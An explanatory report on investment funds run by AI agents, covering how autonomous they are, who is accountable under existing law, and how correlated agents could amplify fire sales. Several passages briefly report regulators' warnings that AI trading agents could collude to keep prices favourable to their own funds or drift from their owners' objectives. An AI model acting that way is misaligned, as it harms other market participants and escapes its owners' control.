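# Investment funds run by AI without direct human oversight: concentration of wealth, systemic risk and accountability

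## What an autonomous fund is and how far such funds exist today

An investment fund is a pool of money invested for the people who put it in. Examples include pension funds, hedge funds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs). Anyone can buy shares in an ETF through a broker. In nearly all funds, a person or committee makes or approves the investment decisions, however much computers help. In an autonomous fund, an AI agent makes and executes the investment decisions without a person approving each one. An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, then chooses and carries out the steps towards it, using tools such as a brokerage account.

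Large retail brokers opened their platforms to such agents in the spring of 2026, and people disagree about how much this changes. One view is that existing law already holds someone responsible for whatever a fund does. Another is that many such funds, acting alike, could destabilise markets, and a third is that capital could grow beyond any person's control. How seriously to take each view depends partly on how independent the agents are and how much money they hold. Public evidence about their independence is patchy, and there is almost none about how much money they hold.

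### Owning, deciding and benefiting

Someone who buys shares with their own savings owns the capital, decides how to invest it and keeps the profit. A fund splits these roles among different people. In a typical pension scheme, trustees hold the assets, a hired manager picks the investments, and retired members live on the income. A written mandate limits what the manager may do. For example, it may allow investment only in large companies, with no more than 5% of the money in any one of them. The manager and the trustees also owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the people whose money it is.

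Putting an AI agent in charge of a fund changes who makes the decisions, but it does not by itself change who owns the money or who collects the profit. In almost every arrangement that exists today, one can still name a person or company that does each. Regulators call the person who ultimately controls an entity or enjoys its income the beneficial owner. An agent that trades a fund's money, however well, is no more its beneficial owner than a human fund manager would be.

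### A rule and a goal

Computers have traded on their own for decades. In algorithmic trading, a computer decides the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human intervention. In the older form, a programmer writes the rule that the computer follows. A simple rule might be to buy a share whenever its 20-day average price rises above its 100-day average, and to sell when it drops back below. Anyone who reads the rule can work out what the program will do at any price.

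An agent starts from a goal, such as growing an account while keeping losses under 10% in any month. It then decides what to read, which securities to consider and when to act. The person who set the goal cannot list the trades in advance. Managers of the new funds like to contrast this with fixed algorithms. Phasic (2026), a Colorado firm that runs a private fund with AI, says its system differs from "static algorithms" because the AI adjusts positions independently and machine learning adapts it to changing markets.

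In practice the distinction is less clear, because many retail customers ask an agent for something very close to an old-fashioned rule. A Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times gives examples such as buying energy stocks as oil prices rise, or selling an options contract once it has earned a certain return. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor also in the report, has an agent that sifts options data for large, aggressive trades, scores them, checks the best one against his own criteria and then buys. The scoring may involve some judgement by the agent.

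### From advice to broad autonomy

Human oversight also comes in degrees. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance, use categories that form a scale. The lowest level of autonomy is decision support, where the agent recommends a trade and a person decides and places the order. Next is action within predefined rules, where the agent may trade without asking but only within set limits, for example in fifty named shares and up to a set amount. With conditional autonomy, the agent needs human approval for certain actions, which might include any order above a given size, and takes the rest alone. With broad autonomy, the agent initiates and executes actions with limited human involvement in real time.

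A fund is autonomous if its AI agent trades freely within fixed limits or has broad autonomy, but not if the agent only advises. A fund whose agent has conditional autonomy may or may not count, depending on how many of its trades need human approval. "Without direct human oversight" means only that nobody approves the individual decisions. In every case, someone still writes the mandate, reviews the results and can usually switch the agent off.

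Products that look alike can sit at quite different points on this scale. Moomoo, an international trading platform, lets customers connect agents such as Claude Code to its systems. In Australia and New Zealand, Moomoo (2026) requires customers to use a password to authorise every order an agent generates, so the agent acts as an adviser that also prepares the orders. Robinhood, a large American broker, keeps the agent's portfolio in a separate account and notifies the customer of each trade without asking for permission, so the agent can trade without oversight while the customer is asleep.

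The general trend is toward more autonomy. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's inquiry into the future of AI in finance, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, went further in June 2026, saying it was unrealistic to rely on a human check for every action an agent takes, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

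### Funds with outside investors

Autonomous control of capital could take four forms, and the most conventional is a fund that takes other people's money under securities law. The plan that attracted the most attention came from Lumenai Investments, a Connecticut firm, on 24 April 2026. *Lumenai to Launch First Fully Agentic AI Hedge Fund* (2026) announced a fund in which AI agents would continuously originate, evaluate and manage the risk of investment ideas. It would follow a global long-short equity strategy, buying shares it expected to rise and betting against others. Lumenai expected to start around 1 June. Hedgeweek's *Lumenai plans launch of fully agentic AI hedge fund* noted that this was subject to operational and regulatory preparations. At the time, the fund was a Delaware limited partnership with no operating history and was not yet accepting investors. As of early December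 2026, there appears to be no public report that it opened.

Lumenai's release also shows why such announcements need careful reading. The main text calls the agents "decision-makers", but the legal disclosures say that they work within predefined objectives and constraints under human supervision, that "autonomous" does not imply unsupervised investment decisions, and that human portfolio managers keep ultimate responsibility for oversight. Marketing departments have reason to overstate a fund's autonomy, while lawyers have reason to understate it, and nobody yet knows how autonomous a fund is if it has not traded.

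Other funds did launch, including Phasic's, which has been running since August 2025. It buys only shares in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The firm describes its AI as "an autonomous portfolio manager" and says software controls enforce investment limits before and after each trade. On the scale above, this is action within predefined rules. Among funds open to outside investors, it is probably the closest match to the definition of an autonomous fund, though the description comes from the firm itself, which was seeking new investors.

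A fund open to the general public followed on 21 August 2026, when Ai Funds (2026), an investment adviser in California, listed an ETF on an American exchange. Its model, BAILA, chooses some 40 to 60 stocks from the 1,000 most heavily traded in the United States, reviews them weekly and can move part of the portfolio into cash. The company states that the AI makes the investment decisions instead of assisting human managers. But BAILA is a statistical model that follows a fixed weekly process: it compares present conditions with more than 30 years of market history, then applies Bayesian probability and portfolio optimisation. This makes it quite different from an agent that is given a goal and works out for itself how to reach it.

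The same caution applies to the larger pools of money called AI funds. Bridgewater, one of the world's biggest hedge fund firms, started a fund of about $2 billion in 2024 that relied on machine learning for its decisions. It had first tried the strategy on about $100 million of an existing fund, and Fortune (2024) reported that co-chief investment officer Greg Jensen was to run the new one. At the Swiss firm RAM, AI agents work at an earlier stage, helping to design strategies rather than running the money. *Ram AI's quest to build an agentic multi-strat*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes a fund with seven strategies, six of which the firm created with the help of agentic AI.

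### Retail accounts

Ordinary brokerage accounts controlled by an AI agent have spread faster than any other form of autonomous fund. Each account holds one person's money and invests it for that person's benefit, so it is a fund only in the loosest sense. But Neil McDonald, who heads Moomoo's American business, told the Wall Street Journal that such customers "are becoming mini hedge funds".

Moomoo (2026) opened its American platform to agents in April. Customers describe what they want in plain English, and the system starts by default with virtual money. McDonald estimated that agents could execute some 20% of the brokerage's trading volume by the end of 2026. This is an executive's forecast for a single firm, and trading volume is a poor measure of wealth, because an agent that buys and sells the same $1,000 of shares ten times a day adds far more volume than an investor who holds $1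 million of shares and rarely trades. Volume "executed by agents" can also include orders that a person first approved, and Moomoo requires this approval from its Australian customers.

Robinhood followed in May, letting customers connect outside agents. By 29 September, more than 150,000 customers had agentic accounts, according to Robinhood (2026), which also announced an agent inside its own app that can analyse markets, build strategies and trade around the clock. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that users choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The company also plans a feature called Loops that runs trading orders continuously, according to BTC-ECHO's *Robinhood plant 24/7-Handel* (2026).

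Robinhood's agents were making nearly 30 million tool queries a day by then, according to TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026). That is about 200 per account. A tool query is any call the agent makes on the broker's systems, and most are presumably requests for a price or a balance rather than trades.

One customer, Colin Edsman, a hairstylist and stay-at-home father, runs several Claude agents from a laptop and has named them: Alex scans the market for promising stocks, Sarah checks open positions before the close, and Elena writes a weekly performance report. Users in the Journal's report were pleased with their returns so far, but a few months of trading by a few volunteers is weak evidence of how well the agents perform.

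### Crypto wallets and treasuries

A crypto wallet is software that holds the secret key to some digital coins, and whoever has the key can spend them. Because software can hold and use a key, an AI agent with its own wallet could trade without a broker or bank, and so without a company that has checked who the customer is. A treasury works the same way on a larger scale, holding the pooled coins of a project or company.

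Well-documented examples of an agent running a treasury alone are hard to find. The closest product from a large company is more limited. Robinhood has extended its agent accounts to cryptocurrencies, and Asianet Newsable's *Why Is HOOD Stock Up 3% Overnight?* (2026) reported that the agent trades from a dedicated account and can use only the funds the customer has deposited there. Robinhood still acts as the broker and knows who the customer is. Some funds are also moving toward autonomy. Hedgeweek's *Valour launches first crypto hedge fund using Neuronomics AI strategy* covers one from September 2026, though people may still make many of the decisions in a hedge fund that uses an AI strategy.

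### Entities with no human member

In the three forms above, someone owns the money and benefits from it. A fourth form would be a company whose founding documents hand every decision to software and whose human members have all left, so that no person owns it, runs it or receives its profits. This remains mostly a legal possibility, and whether the law would recognise such an entity is a separate question.

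### What financial firms report

The best evidence on how far established firms have gone comes from Britain. On 26 October 2026 the two regulators published the fourth survey in their series, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). It drew answers from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, but all the figures on agents come from the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire.

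Of these firms, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year, as DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported. The shares at each level of autonomy overlap, because one firm can use several kinds of agent:

| What the agent may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for some actions | 22% |
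| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

Two per cent of the 105 firms is only two firms. The figures also cover all uses of agents, not just investing. The most common agents were for office productivity and writing code, so a firm in the second row may only have an agent that files documents. When the regulators asked about sensitive activities such as executing trades or initiating payments, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for any of them, even counting plans for the coming year.

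The regulators caution that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector, as The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also notes. The results are also self-reported. A count of firms gives a small adviser the same weight as a giant bank, which matters because the ten heaviest users accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

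A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That would be about 58% of all firms, compared with 2% in Britain. Different definitions of autonomy may explain much of the gap. If the term covers any agent that acts within set rules, the British figure is at least 46%. The two surveys also asked different firms. A global survey summarised in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* found that over half of firms were experimenting with agents but only around 21% were past the pilot stage.

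The accounts agree more closely about trading. Breeden said in June that trading firms used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational tasks, but warned that this could change quickly. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a November Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. At least one amateur investor, a hairstylist, has already let AI do so.

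### How much money agents control

Nobody has published a measurement of how common autonomous funds are. The British survey counts firms, Moomoo's estimate concerns trading volume and Robinhood counts accounts. Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* reports that Numerai, a San Francisco fund, manages more than $900 million, up from about $540 million a year earlier, but the label "AI hedge fund" gives little indication of who approves the trades.

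Robinhood (2026) does not report how much money agents control, but a rough estimate is possible. At the end of October 2026, it had 28.9 million customers with $383 billion on its platform, or about $13,000 each. If its 150,000 agentic accounts each held that average, they would hold about $2 billion in total, roughly half of one per cent of the platform's assets. The true figure could well be lower, because customers put only part of their money in the separate account, or higher, because keen traders tend to have more than the average. Either way, it is a small share of the assets on Robinhood's platform, which are themselves small compared with the world's stock markets.

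### Leverage, liquidity and systemic risk

A small fund can still cause trouble if it borrows. Leverage is a fund's assets divided by its own capital. If a fund has $100 of its own, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares, its leverage is 4. If the shares then fall by 10%, the fund loses $40. It now has $60 of its own and $360 of shares, so its leverage has risen to 6 without anyone deciding to take more risk. To get back to 4, it must sell $120 of shares while prices are falling. In general, a fund with leverage L loses all its capital if its assets fall by 1/L, so an initial fall of 25% would have wiped this fund out.

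Borrowing to invest is common. At the end of October, Robinhood's customers owed it $22.9 billion in margin loans (loans secured on their investments), 39% more than a year before. The broker also plans to offer crypto perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of a coin and never expire, with up to 10 times leverage on Bitcoin and Ether. With 10 times leverage, a 10% fall in the coin's price is enough to wipe out a buyer's stake. The Bank of England had already warned in July that leverage in equity markets had increased significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026).

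How much harm forced selling does depends on liquidity, which is how easily something can be sold quickly without pushing down its price. Shares in a huge company are liquid on a normal day because thousands of people are ready to buy. On a bad day many of them stop buying, and the same $120 sale moves the price further. A fire sale is selling that lowers prices and so forces others to sell. Liquidity also matters to a fund's own investors. Phasic promises its investors that they can withdraw money every quarter, which is safe as long as the fund can sell what it holds.

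Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system spreads and disrupts services the wider economy needs, such as payments and loans. A fund can lose all its investors' money without causing a systemic problem if the loss stops with them. The loss can spread when the fund owes money to banks, or when other funds hold the same shares and must sell too. In August 2007, several funds that traded using computer models rushed to sell at the same time, and all took large losses.

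The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors such threats, has a similar concern about AI agents. In November 2026 it warned that many agents responding to similar information could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Agents at different firms may also run on the same model. In the British survey, three companies accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported with AI model suppliers.

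## The view that existing law already holds someone responsible

Some person or firm chose the AI agent that runs an autonomous fund, gave it money and a goal, and switched it on. People who think existing law is enough hold that this person or firm is responsible for whatever the agent then does, however it makes its decisions. British financial regulators have long worked on that basis, and a leading authority on the American law of agency reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning.

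### An old problem with known remedies

For centuries, people have handed their money to others to invest, and the risks are familiar. Economists call the owner of the money the principal and whoever acts for the owner the agent. The principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting the agent to pursue the principal's interests. Woolley (2021), in *Why Are Financial Markets So Inefficient and Exploitative*, treats this problem as central to finance. Most investors act through fund managers, who know more than their customers and want different things, and Woolley traces mispricing, bubbles and crashes to these differences.

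Pay is a large part of the problem. *The Principal–Agent Problem in Finance*, a literature review from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, finds that badly structured pay can give managers a reason to act against their fiduciary duty. Suppose a manager runs $100 million and keeps 20% of any profit but bears none of the losses. One investment is certain to gain 5%, which would earn the manager $1 million and investors $4 million. Another is equally likely to gain or lose 30%. A selfish manager would choose the second because it pays the manager $3 million on average (either $6 million or nothing), even though investors lose $3 million on average.

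A careless goal can have the same effect on an AI agent as a bonus has on a person. An agent told to gain at least 20% this year will also take the gamble, because the safe investment can never reach that target. Woolley's remedy is for principals to change how they contract with and instruct their agents, and much of this applies to AI agents too. For example, a mandate that forbids any investment that could lose more than 10% rules out the gamble for both a person and a program.

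Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, applied this vocabulary to AI trading in *Principals and Agents*, a Bank speech from November 2026. Human managers who break a mandate can lose their job, their licence and sometimes their freedom, and that prospect keeps most of them careful. The comparison is weaker here because an AI agent has none of these things to lose. Supporters of existing law accept this, so they want the penalty to fall on whoever deployed the agent.

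### Why autonomy is no excuse

In a small Canadian case, a tribunal held an airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022 a man whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could pay full price and claim the discount later, which was not the airline's policy, and Air Canada refused his claim. As D'Souza (2026) recounts in *Principals*, the airline then argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal member called the argument "remarkable" and ordered the airline to pay.

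The ruling only weakly supports a general rule about funds. It came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions set no binding precedent, and it concerned a wrong statement rather than a trade. The airline was also easy to find and could comfortably afford to pay. D'Souza, who runs an AI company, instead concludes from the ruling that the economy needs AI systems that can take responsibility themselves.

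*A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews a forthcoming article by Deborah DeMott, who drafted the standard modern restatement of American agency law. In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, under that person's control, and who owes that person loyalty. Software can do none of this. DeMott therefore classes agentic AI as a tool that one party builds and another uses. She says it is the legal agent of neither, and its ability to work unsupervised makes no legal difference.

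Treating trading software as a tool rather than an employee removes a defence. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job. A fund manager whose software does something unexpected cannot make that argument, because the software is a tool the manager chose to use.

Calling the agent a tool does not always settle who pays, however. When an agent makes a bad trade, the loss normally falls on the account used for the trade, and nobody needs to prove fault. Outsiders harmed by the agent have a harder case. To win a negligence claim, they must usually show that the tool's user was careless, and a firm that tested its agent thoroughly may be able to show that it was not. The victim would then bear the loss even though it is clear who deployed the agent.

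### Rules that ignore the technology

Technology-neutral rules apply to an activity whatever tools a firm uses. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, follows the principle of "same business, same risks, same rules". A firm that manages other people's money needs the same licence and owes its clients the same care whether a committee or an AI agent picks the shares. In 2023 FINMA told the firms it supervises that they could not delegate responsibility for decisions to AI or to outside suppliers.

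One advantage of such rules is that they seldom need updating when technology changes. A rule that a manager must keep within the fund's mandate applies however the manager reaches a decision. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, regulates the technology itself. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and lawmakers had to add provisions for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared the following year.

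Neutral rules also give firms no legal advantage for presenting a decision as human or machine-made. If the law were stricter for autonomous funds, a manager could escape it by having an employee click "approve" on every trade without reading it, while a looser law would give managers a reason to call their funds autonomous. Lumenai's marketing and legal disclosures already give conflicting accounts of how autonomous its agents are, so if a rule depended on the label, people could argue over which description counts. Under a neutral rule, a fund that may put no more than 5% of its money in one company breaks its mandate at 6%, whether a person or an AI placed the order.

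Supporters also argue that the duty should lie with the party best able to prevent harm. That is usually the firm that deploys the agent, since it decides how much money the agent controls, what it may buy, how much it may borrow and when to switch it off. A firm that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to get these choices right.

The argument is less convincing for faults in the AI model. A fund that rents a model from a large developer can test how it behaves, but cannot inspect its training or repair it. The developer is often better placed to prevent or fix these faults, but has little reason to take care if only the deployer is liable. A deployer can shift some of the cost back to the developer by contract, though a small fund has little bargaining power against a company that supplies half the industry.

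### How British regulators apply the view

Nikhil Rathi, the chief executive of the FCA, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee on 13 October 2026 that the regulator was not currently asking for new powers over AI. The Legal 500 reports that his priority was to make full use of its existing powers under financial services, competition and consumer law and anti-money-laundering rules. The FCA would work with the UK's competition, communications and data protection regulators where their responsibilities overlapped.

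The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, one of the statutes on Rathi's list, makes it an offence to manage other people's investments as a business in the UK without authorisation. The rule is neutral about technology and has no exception for firms that leave the work to a machine. In a speech at the Mansion House later in October, Rathi described the FCA as using its existing powers more assertively and named AI among its priorities, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

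British regulation also holds individuals responsible. Financial firms must name senior managers who are responsible for particular parts of the business. If a firm breaks a rule, the FCA can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area, provided it can show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In October, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told firms that senior managers should be personally responsible for AI systems, and that firms should assign that responsibility before deploying a system (Rusu, 2026, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*).

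Hall gave traders much the same warning two years earlier in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), which considered how firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. He was worried about "deep trading agents", semi-autonomous AI systems that human traders may not fully understand. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep? Bank of England warns against AI trading strategies*, heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. That would give a head of trading who cannot explain an agent's behaviour a reason not to let it trade the firm's money.

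Firms also cannot shift responsibility to a supplier. In October the FCA published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice with AI. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), they cover tools that a firm builds itself, buys from a third party or receives as part of another system. The firm remains responsible for managing the risks in every case.

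Even so, the FCA does not treat the existing rules as complete. It plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agents that act on a customer's behalf. The framework would cover how to identify an agent, what authority the customer has delegated to it and who is accountable for what it does. The FCA will also extend its rules on reporting major incidents to serious AI failures and near misses. Rathi told the committee that Parliament might eventually need to move the boundary of regulation, because tools that give only general information, rather than a personal recommendation, currently fall outside it. An investor who acts on such a tool's output may therefore find that no regulated adviser is responsible for it.

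### The charge of "wait and see"

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the FCA for this "wait-and-see" approach and warned that it exposed the public to "potential serious harm". Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* reported that Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, did not believe the financial sector was ready for a major AI-related incident.

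The committee had some basis for the charge. Three months earlier, Hall had told it that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets and would keep monitoring. If the Bank spotted a problem, it would tend to raise it first with the firms involved and then with regulators, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall also acknowledged that the Bank might be missing a risk nobody had thought of.

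The Bank rejected the criticism in April (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Deputy governor Sarah Breeden wrote to the committee that the Bank was already using scenario analysis and simulations to study how AI was changing the financial system. It was also working with other countries' authorities on how AI agents might affect trading, including whether the agents would follow other traders instead of using their own information (herding). In March, the FCA had accepted the committee's recommendation to share examples of good and poor practice, which it published as case studies in October.

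The reply answers the claim that the Bank was doing nothing, but a simulation does not restrain any fund. The two sides disagreed more about timing than blame. Holding firms responsible after something goes wrong can prevent harm, because firms take care to avoid the penalty. But this works only for harms that firms can foresee, and the committee was worried about a kind of failure the industry had not yet experienced.

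In a speech in June, Breeden argued that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are enough as AI becomes more capable. CNA described the speech as a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were sufficient. The view that current law suffices therefore has less support at the Bank than it did at the start of 2026, although Breeden did not suggest that firms should no longer be responsible for their agents.

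### A solvent person behind every agent

The case for relying on existing law depends on every agent having an identifiable person or firm behind it that can pay damages. This is usually true of regulated funds but less clear for retail accounts, the fastest-growing form of autonomous fund. A hairstylist running several trading agents on a laptop has no senior managers to hold responsible, and the FCA's expectations of firms do not apply to a private person investing their own savings. The broker has its own duties, but the customer chose the agent and set its goal.

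Finding the right person is also of little use if that person cannot pay. If a customer with $13,000 borrows to hold $130,000 in Bitcoin contracts, a sudden 15% fall loses $19,500, which is $6,500 more than the customer put in. Unless the broker closes the position in time, it must try to recover the difference from someone who may not have it. Larger funds can have the same problem, because many are limited partnerships, whose investors can lose only what they have committed. And if an agent trades from a crypto wallet that nobody has linked to a person, there may be no one to pursue.

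### Safe firms and a safe market

The other assumption is that the market is safe if every firm is. Suppose twenty funds hold the same share, each with a mandate to sell if the price drops by 5%. Each limit is prudent on its own. Then one large investor sells for ordinary reasons, the price falls by 5%, and all twenty funds sell at once. The price collapses, but no firm is responsible under a system based on the fault of individual firms, because every agent kept to its mandate and every manager took reasonable steps.

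Hall's speech in November 2026 dealt with dangers of this kind. According to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Collusion is a difficult case for the view that AI funds are purely a principal–agent problem, because an agent that learns to keep prices favourable to its own fund may serve its investors well at the expense of everyone who trades with it.

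## The view that AI-run funds can destabilise markets together

When twenty funds with sensible loss limits all sell at once, their combined selling causes the damage, and a rule about any single fund does little to prevent it. People who hold the second view of autonomous funds think AI could make such joint sell-offs more common, faster or larger. Officials in Europe and the United States made this case in four public warnings in 2026.

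At the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that the question was now both whether each firm can use its models well and whether the financial system can observe and contain the resulting behaviour. Tobias Adrian (2026) of the International Monetary Fund, in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, delivered there the same day, was more concerned with speed and with markets that have few safeguards. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, followed in Milan on 16 November with *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), his fourth speech entirely about AI in a year. Business Quarter reported that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that month that agents could cause harm even if each of them works as intended.

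These are mostly warnings about the future. Trading firms still use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks, and the committee judged that agents have only a limited role in the financial functions most important to the system. General worry about AI is not much evidence about trading either. About 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its November stability report named AI as a salient risk, according to CNA, but they pointed to cyberattacks, the complex financing of AI companies and a possible slowdown in those companies' earnings. The case that AI-run funds can destabilise markets therefore depends on how forced selling works and what happened in earlier crises.

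### How forced selling feeds itself

A fund that borrows has to sell after a loss if it wants to keep its leverage steady. Suppose a group of funds holds assets worth A with leverage L, so that its own capital is A/L. Prices then fall by a fraction x. The funds lose Ax, and because their debts have not changed, the whole loss comes out of their own capital, which drops to A/L − Ax. To return to leverage L they can hold only L times that amount, which is A − LAx. They still hold A − Ax, so they must sell the difference:

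sales = (L − 1)Ax

These sales push the price down again. If each $1 billion sold lowers the price by λ, the second fall is k = (L − 1)Aλ times as large as the first. Each fall forces more sales, which cause another fall k times as large. If k is less than 1, the falls add up to about x/(1 − k).

If funds hold $100 billion of assets with leverage of 5, and each $1 billion sold lowers the price by 0.1%, then k is 4 × 100 × 0.1%, or 0.4. An initial fall of 2% forces the funds to sell $8 billion, which lowers the price by another 0.8%. That forces them to sell $3.2 billion more, and by the time the selling stops, the price has fallen by about 3.3% in total.

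With $250 billion in the same position, k reaches 1, so each fall is as large as the last and the formula gives no end to the spiral. That is too pessimistic, because the formula treats A as fixed, while the funds shrink as they sell. The last column of the table recalculates A after every round.

| Assets of the funds | k | Total fall by the formula | Total fall if the funds shrink as they sell |
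|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.2 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $100 billion | 0.4 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| $200 billion | 0.8 | 10% | 6.5% |
| $250 billion | 1 | No limit | 9.8% |

Even with the correction, the largest group turns a 2% fall into one of nearly 10%.

The model's most important omission is buyers. If bargain hunters spend $5 billion for every 1% that the price drops, they absorb half of the $10 billion that the $250 billion group sells. This cuts k from 1 to 0.5, and the initial 2% fall grows to about 4%. The model also leaves out the slack that many funds keep to avoid selling after every loss. On the other hand, it holds λ constant, although each sale usually moves the price further in a panic.

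Leveraged ETFs come closest to the model. They promise a fixed multiple of an index's daily return, so they have to sell after every fall and buy after every rise. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) recorded rapid growth in these funds in July. The Bank saw hedge funds' increased borrowing as a risk to prime brokers, the parts of banks that lend to hedge funds and handle their trades. According to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026), the Bank also warned that many investors had made similar bets on shares that were already rising, which could worsen a fall.

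Even a fund that follows a simple rule, such as a leveraged ETF, can contribute to a fire sale without AI. AI would make a fire sale worse if it caused more money to move in the same direction at once, made each sale push the price down further, or left buyers less time to step in.

### August 2007

The closest real case of many funds making the same trade occurred among quantitative hedge funds in the week of 6 August 2007. These funds use statistical models to buy hundreds of shares and bet against hundreds of others. Because the two sides roughly cancel out, such a fund should lose little when the whole market falls. That week several of them had the worst losses in their history, while the American market ended slightly higher.

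Hedge funds do not publish their holdings, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reconstructed events by simulating a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and bet against those that had done best. It lost 1.2% on the Tuesday, 2.8% on the Wednesday and 2.9% on the Thursday, then gained 5.9% on the Friday. A fund with $8 of positions for each $1 of capital, half of them bets on falling prices, would have lost about a quarter of its capital in three days.

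Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had probably sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses in an unrelated market. Its sales lowered the prices of the shares it owned, and closing its bets raised the prices of the shares it had bet against. Every fund with a similar portfolio lost money on both groups of shares. Some then reached their loss limits and sold too. The rebound on Friday supports this account, because a fall caused by bad news about the companies would have been unlikely to reverse so quickly.

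In a later paper the two economists studied records of individual trades and found signs that market makers, traders who stand ready to buy and sell at all times, began pulling back on 8 August. Without them, each sale moves the price further. The simple model leaves out this rise in λ.

The episode shows that funds can end up with the same positions without sharing a supplier or copying one another. Their analysts had read similar research and tested their ideas on the same historical prices. These strategies became less profitable as investors put more money into them. The average daily return on the simulated one fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. Khandani and Lo argued that funds had borrowed more to make up for the lower returns.

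The episode is weaker evidence about AI. The funds' models had chosen the shares, but people often made the decision to cut risk, and an AI agent might have made it sooner or decided to wait. The explanation is also an inference from simulated returns. Many firms held the same positions and had borrowed heavily, but the losses fell mostly on the funds and their investors, so this was not a systemic crisis.

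### Many agents, one signal

AI could make that kind of overlap more common. Breeden warned that agents responding in similar ways to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in markets already under stress. She thought this more likely if an agent's objectives drift from those its owner gave it. Barr had a similar concern about traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

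If a hundred agents read the same inflation figure and each decides to sell, they are acting independently, though officials often call this herding. Hiding traders' orders from one another might reduce copying, but it would not stop agents from reaching the same conclusion separately.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, work out the mathematics of agents that share a model. Their central point is that adding agents reduces the risk from independent mistakes but not from a mistake all the agents share.

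Suppose there are 100 agents, and on any day each has a 1% chance of wrongly selling everything. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more agents sell on the same day is less than one in ten million. If the fault lies in a model they all use, there is a 1% chance that all 100 sell on the same day. In both cases an average of one agent a day makes the mistake, so a supervisor who checks agents one at a time would see no difference.

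Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If each of N agents has probability p of making the mistake, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the share of agents making it has a variance of:

p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

As N grows, the second term in the square brackets shrinks towards zero, while the first stays the same. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand agents still leave about a fifth of the variance of a single agent.

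Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that respond to each other. If an agent is more likely to sell when others sell, a small disturbance grows, and it grows more if agents defer to one another more under stress. A group can then move together even without a shared fault. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk, and that the way to reduce it is to limit dependence on any single model beforehand. Their numbers are illustrative, however, and they call measuring the real values the central open problem.

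The size of ρ for trading agents therefore has to be estimated from evidence. Two agents running on the same model may have different mandates, see different data and hold different shares, and an agent that has already sold a share can't act on a signal to sell it. The Bank of England's simulations with the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, are meant to show which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

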